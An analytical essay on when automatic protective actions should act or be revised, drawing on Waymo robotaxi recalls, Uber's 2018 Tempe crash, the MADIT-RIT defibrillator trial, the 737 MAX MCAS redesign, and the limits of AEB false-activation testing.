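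These results come from a model of human behaviour, and a machine should not necessarily behave the same way. Bontje, van Waveren and colleagues (2026), in *Knowing When to Move*, reviewed 28 publications that model traffic decisions as the accumulation of evidence. Several comparisons favoured accumulation over a fixed delay or a trigger based on a single moment, but accumulation models did not consistently outperform other kinds. Researchers had tested most of them only on the data used to fit them, and 23 of the 28 publications shared at least one author with the review. The findings also conflict on whether people accept weaker evidence as time runs out, which would be sensible when there is a deadline. *Emotion in an active inference model of human driving* (2026) extends Schumann and colleagues' model and keeps its rule that a driver changes plan only when accumulated surprise reaches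 a threshold.

### The case for an unconditional reflex

An unconditional reflex is useful when there is too little time to gather evidence. *The “Clinician’s illusion” and the epidemiology, diagnosis and treatment of depressive disorders* recounts Nesse's example of an impala that hears a noise too loud to be a mouse but not loud enough to be certainly a lion. The impala could learn more by investigating, but it might not survive the delay. A car at 40 mph travels almost 11 metres in the 0.6 seconds that the simulated driver spent accumulating evidence.

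A reflex is also easier to verify. Suppose a braking rule depends only on distance and closing speed. With 200 possible distances and 100 possible speeds, engineers can check all 20,000 combinations. If the rule depends on the last ten readings of both, there are about 10⁴³ possible sequences. Many of these are physically impossible, but far too many remain to check one by one.

The best argument for a reflex, though, is that later mistakes can't cancel it. In autumn 2025, some Waymos stopped correctly for school buses with flashing red lights, then set off again while the lights were still flashing or the stop arm was still out. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), the software determined that the car might be blocking the bus or another priority vehicle and "reasoned" that it should move. The feature for getting out of the way already existed, but it caused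 this behaviour only after a software release changed how the cars predicted what others would do. Waymo knew of 12 related traffic citations and no collisions. Its remedy prioritised staying stopped for the bus over getting out of the way.

Waymo's fix may not have solved the problem. Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026) reports that NHTSA opened a new query in November 2026 into whether the remedy had failed, and that most of the violations it is examining came after Waymo said it had deployed the fix. The later violations may have a different cause.

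The need for speed doesn't justify a reflex that skips a check if the check fits into the first 0.4 seconds. Verifying a reflex's rule shows that it gives the right output for each input, but not that the input is right. For example, after its collision in 2023, the Cruise robotaxi followed its rule for side impacts and dragged a woman who had been in front of it. The school-bus failure is a more serious warning against letting a car revise its beliefs, but it may be an argument against revising them for bad reasons. Whether the car was blocking the bus had no bearing on whether a child might cross. A better rule would have kept the car in place until the lights stopped flashing and the arm folded away, and the car would still have been revising a belief.

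### The case for revision

A machine usually has the least evidence about a danger when it first detects it. If a car brakes for an object that turns out to be an empty bag, it should release the brakes before someone hits it from behind. The harm from the response can also change. A motorcyclist may appear behind a braking car, or a stop that was sensible for ten seconds may become dangerous after ten minutes. An automatic response that ignores such changes is right only while the conditions its designers assumed still hold.

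The simulated driver that braked to a halt too early supports this argument, since a little more evidence would have shown it where to steer. Even a strong braking reflex needs a way to end, because otherwise the car may stay on someone's foot until a crew arrives to lift it.

Each time a waiting car reconsiders whether to go, it has another chance to make a mistake. Suppose a car waits 20 seconds for a school bus and reconsiders ten times a second, with a 1-in-1,000 chance each time of wrongly deciding to go. If the errors are unrelated, the chance of setting off too early is about 18%. Errors in successive moments tend to be related, so the real figure would probably be lower, but even a small error rate per decision can make the overall risk far too high. Requiring several results to agree before the car moves would help against random errors, but not if the car keeps misreading the scene.

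Software can also make mistakes when it loses sight of a person. Waymo issued a recall in November 2026 after a collision in which one of its cars had followed a police officer's directions before the officer was briefly hidden from view. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) describes the fault as a failure to stay stopped for police hand signals. If the car set off because it could no longer see the officer, it treated a blocked view as the end of the instruction. The Cruise software made a similar mistake when it lost track of the woman beside the car.

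A revision rule can guard against this by requiring positive evidence that the danger has gone, such as an officer waving the car on. It would not be enough for the officer to disappear behind a van. If no such evidence arrives, someone has to be able to end the stop, and to respond faster than Waymo's remote staff did during the San Francisco blackout.

A fixed reflex is therefore most useful in the first second or so, when delay is dangerous and the car can gather little new evidence. Once the car has slowed or stopped, reconsidering the response becomes more useful, because mistakes are easier to correct and new evidence keeps arriving. The exception is a car stopped in fast traffic, which another vehicle may reach before the car can gather more evidence.

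### Avoiding one hazard by driving into another

Robotaxis can also keep moving when they should stop. In April 2026, six Waymos drove past signs closing freeway ramps in Phoenix and entered roadworks. On 18 May, seven more drove between the cones of closed lanes in the San Francisco Bay Area. There were no collisions or injuries, according to Transport Topics' *Waymo Recalls Robotaxis Over Driving Through Work Zones*.

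Waymo recalled the software in 3,871 vehicles. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), the company writes that in the Bay Area cases the software wrongly prioritised avoiding other freeway hazards "and/or" did not recognise the roadworks. If the cars were avoiding another hazard, a protective action took them into a place where people might be working on foot, but if they only failed to recognise the roadworks, the error was a missed activation. The filing doesn't show how many cars made each mistake or identify the other hazards.

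The action threshold needs an adjustment for such cases. Entering a closed lane is dangerous whether or not the hazard in the open lane is real, just as Nesse's animal uses calories either way. Suppose there is a 50% chance that debris ahead will cause 100 units of harm. Steering into the closed lane avoids the debris but does 30 units of harm on average to workers and passengers. Doing nothing has an expected harm of 50, so steering is better than doing nothing. But if braking in the open lane would prevent 80% of the harm from the debris and do 5 units of harm to traffic behind, its total expected harm is only 15. A threshold compares one action with doing nothing, so a car with several possible responses also has to compare them with one another.

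The June software update gave construction zones more weight relative to other freeway hazards and made cars slow down when they detected that they might be in one. Both changes are sensible, but a fixed ranking of hazards could keep a car out of an empty closed lane even when a person is lying in the open lane.

Waymo began returning to freeways on 25 June. Between 1 October and 6 November, its cars entered closed freeway lanes eight more times. Wilkins (2026) reports in *Waymo Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles* that the company updated its software on 6 November to "reduce exposure to closed freeway lanes". On 9 November, three more cars entered lanes closed with cones.

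California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo from the state's freeways two days later. In KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’*, a department spokesperson cited "recurring incursions" into active construction zones, including three cars near Burlingame. A Waymo's attempt to pass police running a traffic break on Highway 280 in San Francisco also contributed to the order. Paoletto (2026) also describes this incident in *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*. In a traffic break, as Hogan explains in *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis*, a patrol car weaves slowly across all the lanes with its lights on to hold back traffic while crews clear the road ahead. The Waymo drove briefly onto the shoulder before the police blocked it. Going around a slow vehicle is normally reasonable, but this one was driving slowly to warn traffic behind it.

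Waymo then paused driverless freeway trips in all its markets and filed a recall covering 4,488 vehicles. At the end of November it was still working on a permanent fix. *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (Sataua, 2026) quotes the company's estimate that its cars have 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers. That figure may well be right, but closed freeway lanes make up a tiny part of the miles behind it, so it is weak evidence of how safely the cars handle them.

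Waymo's cars have thus both stopped unnecessarily and failed to stop when they should have. Making them less cautious everywhere would help with the first problem but could worsen the second. The earlier numbers show why a uniform change achieves so little. With a 10% suspicion, braking on the empty street avoids 9.1 more units of harm than it causes on average, while braking in dense traffic causes 8 more than it avoids. If the two situations are equally common, always braking is slightly better than never braking, but braking only on the empty street is far better than either.

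## What happened when protective actions were delayed or limited

Engineers can restrain an automatic protective action by delaying it or limiting what it does. Uber did both in its test cars, one of which killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, in March 2018. Cardiologists tried similar restraints on implanted defibrillators in a trial published in 2012, and fewer patients died. Boeing put firm limits on an automatic function of its 737 MAX airliner only after two crashes had killed 346 people.

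### What Uber's software made of the pedestrian

At 9:58 pm on 18 March 2018, a Volvo XC90 controlled by Uber's automated driving system was travelling at almost 45 mph in the right-hand lane of a lit road. A woman was pushing a bicycle across the road from the left, well away from any crosswalk. The software first detected her 5.6 seconds before impact, when she was about 350 feet away. The NTSB, which investigates transport accidents in the US, used the car's data to reconstruct what happened next.

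| Seconds before impact | Speed | Classification | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | 44.3 mph | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | 44.6 mph | Unknown object | Stationary |
| 4.2 | 44.8 mph | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | 44.8 mph | Vehicle | Along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | 44.7 mph | Switches between vehicle and unknown | Switches between stationary and along the next lane |
| 2.6 | 44.6 mph | Bicycle | Stationary |
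| 2.5 | 44.6 mph | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
| 1.5 | 43.8 mph | Unknown object | Stationary, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | 43.2 mph | Bicycle | In the car's lane |

Each time the classification changed, the software stopped using its record of her earlier positions. Without that record it could not detect her movement, so it usually predicted that she would stay where she was. When a classification lasted long enough to build up a short history, the software combined that history with an assumed goal. For a vehicle or bicycle in a traffic lane, that goal was to travel along the lane, so the software still did not predict that she would cross.

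Uber's software never classified the woman in Tempe as a pedestrian. If it had done so consistently, it might have used her measured speed to predict that she would cross, although Uber had not programmed it to expect people to cross outside crosswalks. Even without a label, her recorded positions would have shown that she was moving towards the car's lane. She was only walking, whereas the pedestrian Cruise's robotaxi lost track of was tumbling over another car.

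### The one-second pause

At 1.2 seconds before impact, the software detected an emergency, which Uber defined as needing to brake harder than 7 metres per second squared, or to increase braking faster than 5 metres per second squared each second, to avoid a collision. The car then held back its braking for one second, or until the human operator took over, while the software checked the hazard and looked for another path. Uber called this "action suppression".

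Uber told investigators that it had added the pause because false alarms could make the car perform extreme manoeuvres for no reason. It had some cause to worry. In the 18 months before the crash, its test cars had been in 37 other crashes and incidents while driving themselves, and in 25 of these another vehicle rear-ended the test car. The count does not show how many followed needless braking.

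The pause had a serious flaw, which is clearest when the obstacle is stationary. The pause began only when avoiding a collision already required more braking than Uber allowed. A second later, a car at 45 mph would be 20 metres closer and would need to brake even harder. After the pause, the car was to brake hard only if that would avoid the collision completely; otherwise, it would sound an alert and slow gently. The car would therefore never brake hard for a real, stationary obstacle in an emergency.

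That left emergency braking to the operator, but the car did not alert her when the pause began. She was streaming a television show on her phone and looked up about a second before impact. The alert came 0.2 seconds before impact, and she took hold of the wheel 0.02 seconds before impact. The car hit the woman at 39 mph, and the operator braked 0.7 seconds later.

### How much of the harm came from the delay

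Based on its recorded speeds, the car was about 22 metres from the point of impact when the pause began. The first four rows below are estimates from those speeds, assuming the brakes respond instantly. The last two rows are the NTSB's findings.

| What might have been different | Result |
|---|---|
| No pause, but Uber's limits on braking still apply | Impact at about 35 mph |
| No pause, and braking at 7 m/s² at once | Impact at about 18 mph |
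| No pause, and the hardest braking possible on that road | Stops one or two metres short |
| Software predicts her path 2.5 seconds before impact | Stops within Uber's limits |
| Volvo's own AEB is switched on | No collision in 17 of 20 simulations, under 10 mph in the other three |
| Operator is watching the road | Probably avoids the crash or softens it |

Removing the pause alone would have helped less than one might expect, because Uber also limited how quickly braking could build up. The car would have needed 1.4 seconds to reach its full permitted braking, and it had only 1.2 seconds left. The caps on braking therefore caused much of the harm. If the car had approached more slowly, the woman would also have had more time to get clear, almost half a second more in the second row.

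The software had already missed a better chance to brake before the pause began. At 2.5 seconds before impact the car was about 48 metres away, and braking at 5.5 metres per second squared would have stopped it, even if the braking had built up gradually. That stop would not have counted as an emergency under Uber's definition, so there would have been no pause. Poor belief revision turned a fairly ordinary stop into an emergency, and the pause and the caps then prevented the car from dealing with it.

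Late recognition was not the only problem, because even that might have been enough if the car had then braked as hard as it could. In Volvo's simulations, its AEB began braking 1.4 seconds before impact, only 0.2 seconds before Uber's software recognised the emergency. Volvo assumed ideal sensors, but Thatcham Research, a British testing organisation, recreated the crash on a closed course with the same model of car. With AEB on, the car either avoided the dummy or hit it much more slowly.

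Uber had disabled the Volvo system during automated driving because Volvo's radar used the same frequencies as Uber's and the brakes could not rank commands from two systems. By the time Uber resumed testing in December 2018, it had moved its own radars to another frequency, and it left Volvo's automatic emergency braking on.

The NTSB calculated that an attentive operator would have had 2 to 4 seconds to begin responding in time to prevent the crash. This operator had been looking down towards her phone for 34% of the time the car was moving. That was her failure, but investigators also described long lapses of attention as a typical effect of supervising automation that rarely fails. Uber relied on operators as a backup, but about five months before the crash it had cut their number from two to one per car, and it seldom reviewed its videos of them.

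After the crash, Uber changed the software to keep an object's history when its classification changed and to expect pedestrians away from crosswalks. It also let the car brake hard even if that would only make a collision less severe, and gradually removed the pause.

A single crash can't show how many needless stops the pause had prevented, or whether any of those stops would have injured someone. The NTSB accepted that briefly suppressing an action may be reasonable in an experimental system, as long as other layers of protection remain. In Tempe, nothing else was ready to stop the car during the one-second pause.

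### A trial of slower defibrillators

An implantable cardioverter-defibrillator monitors the heart and treats dangerously fast rhythms that start in its lower chambers. It can interrupt them with a burst of small, rapid pulses, called anti-tachycardia pacing, or with a strong shock. Treatment is inappropriate if the heart was not in one of those rhythms. In an earlier trial, fast rhythms from the upper chambers caused more than 80% of the inappropriate shocks, according to *Optimal Timing of Cardioverter-Defibrillator Implantation in Patients with Left Ventricular Dysfunction*.

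Doctors used to program implantable defibrillators with short detection times and low heart-rate thresholds. *Outcomes Following Standardized Implantable Cardioverter-defibrillator Reprogramming* reports that they believed these settings were necessary to prevent sudden death, even though the settings led to more inappropriate shocks.

The MADIT-RIT trial, which the cardiologist Arthur Moss presented in November 2012, tested that belief. Moss and colleagues randomly assigned 1,500 patients to one of three defibrillator settings and followed them for an average of 1.4 years. All the patients had received their defibrillators as a precaution, before they had any life-threatening heart rhythm.

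| Group | Wait before treatment, by heart rate per minute | Patients treated inappropriately | Deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conventional (514 patients) | 170–199: 2.5 s; 200 or more: 1 s | 20% | 34 (6.6%) |
| High-rate (500 patients) | 170–199: no treatment; 200 or more: 2.5 s | 4% | 16 (3.2%) |
| Delayed (486 patients) | 170–199: 60 s; 200–249: 12 s; 250 or more: 2.5 s | 5% | 21 (4.3%) |

Both new settings cut inappropriate treatment by about three-quarters or more. *Optimal Strategies to Reduce Inappropriate Implantable Cardioverter-defibrillator Shocks* reports a hazard ratio for death of 0.45 in the high-rate group, meaning its patients died at a little under half the rate of those in the conventional group. That was about one fewer death for every 29 patients.

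The evidence that waiting itself saved lives is weaker. Devices in the high-rate group limited treatment mainly by not treating rhythms below 200 beats per minute, rather than by waiting longer. The group with the long waits also had fewer deaths than the conventional group, but the difference narrowly missed statistical significance. The delayed setting clearly reduced needless treatment and probably did not increase deaths, even though the device could wait a full minute during a fast heart rhythm.

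### Why waiting helped

Many fast rhythms from the heart's lower chambers end by themselves. A device that waits 60 seconds before treating avoids treating a rhythm that would have stopped after 20, whereas one that waits only 2.5 seconds treats it. Such rhythms also often ended quickly in hospital monitoring at UCSF, where a 10-second delay would have eliminated most of the true alarms for them.

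A defibrillator may correctly identify and treat a fast heart rhythm without helping the patient. The American College of Cardiology's *Multicenter Automatic Defibrillator Implantation Trial–Reduce Inappropriate Therapy* (2012) reports that appropriate treatments also fell in the trial, without more harm to patients. If all the missing treatments would have saved lives, deaths should have risen. *Wearing Protection or Wearing Assumptions?*, a review of wearable defibrillators, points out that stopping a fast rhythm proves only that the device works, not that the patient would otherwise have died.

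Waiting also gives the device more evidence. At 180 beats per minute, it records seven or eight beats in 2.5 seconds and 180 in a minute. The extra beats help most if they reveal a change, such as the rhythm slowing or becoming irregular, and much less if the device keeps misreading an upper-chamber rhythm in the same way, just as extra camera frames do not correct a misread shadow.

Needless treatment can also do harm. Shocks can weaken the heart muscle or set off new rhythm problems. In an earlier trial, patients who received inappropriate shocks had twice the risk of death, although this may be because sicker patients received more of them. The American College of Cardiology suggested that anti-tachycardia pacing might also be harmful, which would be surprising because patients often don't feel it. It called the trial's results "hypothesis generating". That caution is sensible because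 the main comparison is between 34 deaths and 16.

Other studies support longer waits, at least for reducing needless treatment. In the earlier PREPARE study, less aggressive settings reduced the share of patients shocked in the first year from 17% to 9%, without increasing fainting from abnormal rhythms. The ADVANCE III trial compared devices that required 18 of 24 successive heartbeats to be fast with devices that required 30 of 40. At 200 beats per minute, that raises the minimum wait from about 5 seconds to 9. *Optimal Strategies to Reduce Inappropriate Implantable Cardioverter-defibrillator Shocks* reports that the longer wait led to fewer inappropriate shocks without increasing fainting.

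*The Defibrillation Conundrum* describes a registry of more than 500 patients whose devices treated only rhythms above 220 beats per minute. No deaths were attributed to that setting, but the registry had no comparison group, so it doesn't show whether other settings would have done better.

Doctors have changed how they program defibrillators. *Cardiac resynchronization therapy with a defibrillator in non‐ischemic and ischemic patients*, a Japanese study, describes the settings recommended after MADIT-RIT. For rhythms between 170 beats per minute and a threshold set between 200 and 250, the device waits 60 seconds before treating them or only records them. Above that threshold, it still uses pacing and shocks.

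These results don't support a long wait during ventricular fibrillation, when the heart is not pumping. MADIT-RIT kept the wait at 2.5 seconds for heart rates of 250 beats per minute or more. Its patients had no history of life-threatening heart rhythms, so the results may not apply to someone who has survived a cardiac arrest.

### The 737 MAX

The Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), the automatic function involved in the two 737 MAX crashes, pushed the nose down at high angles of attack. The angle of attack is the angle at which the wing meets the air, and if it becomes too high, the wing loses lift and stalls. According to a review of the aircraft by the US aviation regulator (FAA, 2020), MCAS was meant to make the control column feel as heavy as regulations require. The column felt too light near a stall because the MAX had larger engines, mounted further forward than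 on earlier 737s. People often describe MCAS more broadly as a system for preventing stalls.

MCAS was partly about handling, but it worked like an automatic protective system. It relied on a single sensor for signs of danger and responded by moving the horizontal stabiliser on the tail, without any pilot action.

Lion Air Flight 610 crashed off Indonesia on 29 October 2018, killing all 189 people on board. A repair shop had miscalibrated the plane's left angle-of-attack sensor by about 21 degrees, and nobody had caught the error. After the pilots retracted the flaps, MCAS responded to a high angle of attack that did not exist.

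Each MCAS activation could move the stabiliser by up to 2.5 degrees, which took about nine seconds. Pilots could counter it with the electric trim switches on the control wheel, but when they released the switches, MCAS reset, and five seconds later it pushed the nose down again. It moved the stabiliser by a fixed amount each time, regardless of the stabiliser's current position. If a pilot reversed only 1.5 degrees after each full activation, five activations would leave the stabiliser 5 degrees out of position. The FAA found that repeated activations could leave the aircraft so far out of trim that the crew could not hold the nose up with the control column alone.

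Under this design, a pilot's correction caused the system to start again. The unchanged faulty reading provided no new evidence of danger, but the pilots' repeated trimming was evidence that the system might be wrong.

### Could the pilots override it?

The pilots had two cut-out switches that disabled the stabiliser motor, and with it MCAS. The day before the Lion Air crash, a different crew had used them on the same aircraft and landed safely. The FAA concluded at the time that an average crew could diagnose and handle the problem. In November 2018 it ordered airlines to give pilots a revised procedure. Four months later, Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302 crashed, killing 157 people, after MCAS again activated on bad sensor data.

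Investigators disagreed about how much the pilots were responsible. Werfelman (2023), in *Uncommanded Inputs*, reports that the Ethiopian authorities gave "repetitive and uncommanded" nose-down inputs as the probable cause. According to Aviation Week's *Ethiopian-Led 737 MAX Probe Ignores Human Factors Issues*, the NTSB replied that the crew could have recovered if they had managed the situation properly. Both could be right, since the switches worked but two of the three crews known to have faced the fault still crashed.

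Boeing's assumptions made it less likely that pilots would override MCAS effectively. Boeing followed FAA guidance in assuming that pilots would react within three seconds, but the Lion Air crew took longer, according to AirlineRatings' *Lion Air MAX report finds Boeing, airline, pilots contributed to tragedy*. The Congressional Research Service's *Boeing 737 Max to Fly Again, Clouded by Certification Concerns* adds that Boeing had not advised airlines to train pilots about MCAS. Neither aircraft had an indicator to warn of a possible sensor failure. The crews had to diagnose a system they knew little about while several other alarms distracted them.

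### Making the reflex answer to evidence

Boeing kept MCAS but changed the conditions under which it could act.

| | Original design | Redesign |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence needed | One sensor reports a high angle of attack | Two sensors must agree to within 5.5 degrees |
| Repetition | Could act again five seconds after the pilots released the trim switches | One activation until the angle has fallen well below the threshold and risen again |
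| Authority | A fixed movement each time, which could accumulate | No more than 2.5 degrees per event, and a stop that leaves the pilots enough control |

The Lion Air sensors disagreed by almost four times the new limit, so the redesigned system would not have activated. Boeing set the limit at 5.5 degrees to allow for normal differences between sensors on opposite sides of the fuselage. Comparing two sensors can't show which one is wrong, and if both erred in the same direction they could still agree on a false reading. With the other two changes, a lasting false reading could trigger only one limited movement, which the pilots could correct without setting off another.

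When its sensors disagree, MCAS switches itself off for the rest of the flight, and the crew sees an alert that requires no action. This works because losing MCAS does little harm. Leeham News' *FAA recertifies Boeing 737 MAX* calls it good to have but not necessary for flying the plane, although the FAA says the MAX could not meet the agency's handling rules without it. Switching off a car's emergency braking whenever its camera and radar disagreed would do far more harm, because they often disagree and a pedestrian may die if the car fails to brake.

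The FAA also required that safe flight after any foreseeable stabiliser failure not depend on how quickly the crew carried out a procedure. Pilots could still override MCAS, but safe flight no longer depended on their doing so in time.

The crashes showed that, with the original design, one bad sensor could lead to disaster. They don't show how much each part of the redesign contributes to safety, because it was introduced along with new training, procedures and wiring, and the FAA relied on analysis, simulator tests and flight tests. Indonesian investigators listed nine contributing factors in the Lion Air crash. One, according to Cranfield University's *Lion Air Flight 610*, was that the previous crew's use of the emergency procedure was missing from the aircraft's log, so neither the mechanics nor the next crew knew about it.

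### Speed of danger, value of waiting and power to override

| | Uber's test car | Defibrillators in MADIT-RIT | Original MCAS |
|---|---|---|---|
| How fast the danger grew | Impact 1.2 seconds after the software recognised the emergency | Seconds to minutes, depending on the rhythm | Each false activation took up to nine seconds, and their effects accumulated |
| What a short wait could teach | Very little | Whether the rhythm would end by itself | Nothing, if the same faulty sensor supplied the evidence |
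| Who could override | An operator who was looking away and got no timely warning | Nobody in the moment, as the doctor had chosen the settings beforehand | Pilots who had not been trained on the system |

Uber and the cardiologists both used delay, but in opposite ways. In the delayed group of MADIT-RIT, the device waited longest for the slowest of the fast rhythms and hardly at all for the fastest. Uber's car braked normally for mild hazards and paused only when the need for braking was greatest. A delay that shortens as the danger becomes more urgent is much easier to defend than a fixed one like Uber's, which was also more than twice the 0.4 seconds available for checking in the earlier example of a car at 40 mph.

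A system can also get more evidence without waiting longer. The 737 MAX already carried a second sensor, so checking it would have added practically no delay. Uber's software had been tracking the pedestrian for more than four seconds when it paused to verify the hazard. If it had kept her earlier positions, they would have provided more information than another second of tracking, and it could have used them before hard braking became necessary.

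The possibility of human override seems to have made some of the riskier choices easier to accept. Uber let its car operate without hard braking because an operator was supposed to be ready, and Boeing relied on pilots to react within seconds. A patient cannot correct a defibrillator during an abnormal rhythm, so its settings have to be right in advance. Moss and colleagues compared different settings in 1,500 people and counted the deaths. Boeing, by contrast, had not examined the effects of repeated false activations of MCAS before the MAX entered service, according to AirlineRatings.

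## How to test for harmful caution

No trial like the randomised defibrillator trial seems to exist for cars that brake or stop by themselves. Companies and regulators rely mostly on crash statistics and a few track tests, which are better at detecting too little caution than too much.

### What crash statistics leave out

After a rear-end crash, police and insurers usually blame the driver behind. That is often fair, because drivers should leave room to stop, but it gives people little reason to ask why the front car braked. The crash record may look the same whether a robotaxi was waiting at a red light or braked hard for a shadow.

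Police crash data also generally omit vehicles that were not in the collision itself. Waymo therefore excludes crashes in which nothing touched its car, such as the one after a Waymo stopped on US 101, when it compares its cars with human drivers. This is reasonable, since the human figures also omit drivers who caused a crash without being hit, but the comparison then leaves out one of the main harms of a bad stop for both Waymo and human drivers.

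Some events never reach the regulator. A 45-minute stop across an on-ramp is not a crash, and even one of the four Zoox collisions fell outside the federal reporting rules. Starting from hard-braking records, as NHTSA did with Zoox, is a better way to find harmful caution than starting from crashes, because it also turns up near misses. It would still miss a car that rolls gently to a halt in a fast lane.

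### Waymo's record against human drivers

Waymo estimates that its driverless cars have had 82% fewer injury crashes than average human drivers would have over the same distance in the same areas. The estimate covers 271.3 million miles up to June 2026 and counts crashes regardless of fault. The reduction varies greatly by crash type.

| Injury crashes | Expected of human drivers | Waymo | Difference |
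|---|---|---|---|
| All types | About 1,020 | About 180 | −82% |
| Between vehicles at junctions | 404 | 15 | −96% |
| With pedestrians | 93 | 7 | −93% |
| Front of one vehicle into rear of another | 169 | 88 | −48% |

Front-to-rear crashes make up about a sixth of the human total but almost half of Waymo's. In a two-car crash of this kind, one of the two cars is hit from behind, so roughly 85 of the 169 human-driven cars would have been hit that way. Understanding AI's review of 78 serious crashes found none in which a Waymo rear-ended another vehicle, so Waymo's cars were probably the ones hit in nearly all of their 88 front-to-rear crashes. If so, Waymo's cars are hit from behind about as often as human drivers are, and Waymo's improvement in this category comes almost entirely from not hitting the car in front.

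This shows where caution could be causing harm, but it doesn't prove that Waymo's cars brake needlessly. Taxis stop often to pick people up, and minor rear-end injuries may be missing from police records more often than Waymo's correction allows for.

The overall reduction in injury crashes would barely change if needless stops contributed to more of them. Suppose such stops contributed to 10 of Waymo's 180 or so injury crashes. Ten more such crashes would have lowered the reduction only from 82% to 81%. The overall figure also combines results from many versions of the software. Bryan Reimer, a researcher at MIT, told Sataua that the constant changes make it hard to draw firm conclusions from miles driven earlier.

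A good total is strong evidence that replacing human drivers with these cars on these streets reduces injuries. It doesn't show whether a particular stop was right, because that depends on what else the car could have done at that moment, which the total doesn't record. The company says the comparison is not meant to establish what level of safety is reasonable. The comparison also covers only surface streets, so it provides little evidence about stopping on a freeway.

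### The official false-activation tests

The US standard for AEB in cars and light trucks, FMVSS 127, includes two tests for needless braking. In both, the car drives straight ahead at 80 km/h (50 mph) in daylight. In one test, it approaches a steel plate flat on the road, 2.4 metres wide and 25 millimetres thick, like those that cover roadworks. In the other, it drives between two parked dummy cars with 4.5 metres between their nearest front wheels. According to eCFR's *Standard No. 127; Automatic emergency braking systems for light vehicles*, the car fails if its system adds 0.25 g or more of peak deceleration, about 2.5 metres per second squared, to what the driver's braking produces.

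Testers run each test with the brake pedal untouched and again with it pressed 1.1 seconds before the car reaches the plate or the parked cars. The second version checks whether the system adds needless force to ordinary braking.

Consumer Reports argued that 0.25 g was too lenient because passengers would notice it. NHTSA replied that the limit applies to peak deceleration, so the brief pulse that Consumer Reports described would probably fail. But a longer, gentler slowdown could still pass. A car braking at 0.24 g for two seconds would lose about 10 mph, as much as in the milder Tesla complaints.

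The test conditions also exclude many of the situations that cause false braking. Testers must not drive the car under a bridge or an overhead sign, in rain or fog, or towards a low sun. The Center for Auto Safety asked for a railway-crossing test, but the regulator declined. It acknowledged its two tests were a baseline and "by no means comprehensive", and said it expected carmakers to do the rest because excessive false braking could count as a safety defect. The long Honda investigation shows that this incentive works slowly.

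Several carmakers warned that FMVSS 127 would cause more needless braking because it requires a car to avoid a stationary vehicle from speeds of up to 80 km/h without the driver's help. NHTSA answered that a 2023 Toyota Corolla Hybrid had avoided every stopped or slower vehicle at the proposed speeds. That result shows that a car can meet the requirement, but not how often the same car would brake needlessly on ordinary roads.

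Ford cited an internal study in Germany in which AEB led to more rear-end collisions when the difference in speed exceeded 60 km/h. NHTSA could not find the study, and added that such crashes might not happen if every vehicle had AEB that met the standard. This is weak reassurance because older cars will be on the road for decades and the standard does not apply to motorcycles or heavy lorries.

The standard is not yet in force. Carmakers challenged it in court in January 2025, and the case has been on hold since February 2025, according to *The Road Ahead for FMVSS 127* (Harris, Cheatum and Brown, 2026). On 24 November 2026, NHTSA proposed moving the main deadline from September 2029 to September 2031. Its administrator says in *Trump’s Transportation Department Extends Automatic Emergency Braking Mandate by Two Years* that the technology "has not progressed as much as expected". In preliminary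 tests, 2025 models had trouble at high speed and in low light.

The agency is also asking for data on false braking and the dangers of unexpected braking, which could lead to better tests. A road-safety group quoted in *Feds Want to Delay Critical Automatic Emergency Braking Tech in New Cars* (Perez, 2026) called the delay unnecessary and dangerous. The 2029 deadline stands until the agency adopts the proposal.

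*UN Regulation No. 152* (2020), which many other countries use, sets a broader duty. It requires carmakers to design AEB to avoid braking "where the driver would not recognise an impending collision". This is close to judging an activation by whether the driver would have expected it. Carmakers have to demonstrate compliance for a list of scenarios during a wider assessment of the car's electronic controls.

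According to a Japanese proposal summarised by GlobalAutoRegs, the original list came from a rule for heavy vehicles on highways, and nobody had checked that it suited cars in towns. GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R152* records a revision meant to improve the assessment, in force since September 2021. The UN requirement covers more situations than the two US tests, but the US limit on deceleration is much easier to measure.

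### How little a clean result proves

Suppose a car has a probability *p* of braking needlessly in each run of a test. The chance of *n* clean runs in a row is (1 − *p*)ⁿ, if the runs are independent. Setting this to 5% gives the highest failure rate that a clean record leaves plausible by the usual 95% standard:

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05, \quad \text{so} \quad p \approx \frac{3}{n}.$$

Statisticians call this the rule of three. It works well for about 30 or more runs. The first row below uses the exact formula instead.

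| Clean runs | The failure rate could still be as high as |
|---|---|
| 4 | 53% |
| 30 | 10% |
| 300 | 1% |
| 30,000 | 1 in 10,000 |
| 3,000,000 | 1 in 1,000,000 |

The US false-activation tests use a steel plate and parked cars, and it takes four runs to try each test once with the driver braking and once without. More runs would put a tighter limit on the false-activation rate, but only for that plate and those parked cars in similar light, so even 300 passes over the plate without false braking would be no evidence about bridges.

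Road mileage covers more situations, but the same arithmetic applies. A test fleet that drives 300,000 miles without a needless hard stop could still have a true rate of one per 100,000 miles. At that rate, a million cars each driving 12,000 miles a year would make 120,000 needless hard stops annually. A software update that changes the braking also weakens the old evidence, so a cautious tester would start counting again.

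### Testing danger and its absence in pairs

A matched pair is two runs of the same scene, one with a real danger and one with something that only resembles it. The first might have a stationary lorry under a bridge, and the second just the bridge and its shadow. Everything else stays the same, so a difference in braking shows that the car can distinguish the two.

In one FMVSS 127 test, a child-sized dummy runs out from behind two parked cars while the tested car approaches at up to 50 km/h. Repeating the run without the dummy would show whether the car brakes for the dummy or for the parked cars.

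The two official false-activation tests don't fill this gap. They take place at 80 km/h, but the standard requires pedestrian braking only below 73 km/h. A carmaker could switch off pedestrian braking above that speed, and neither test would then show whether it activates falsely at lower speeds.

Suppose two systems face 100 such pairs. System A brakes for the child 98 times and for the parked cars alone 60 times. System B brakes for the child 94 times and for the parked cars alone 4 times. System A would rank first on a test that counts only avoided collisions, but it responded correctly to both scenes in at most 40 pairs, compared with at least 90 for System B.

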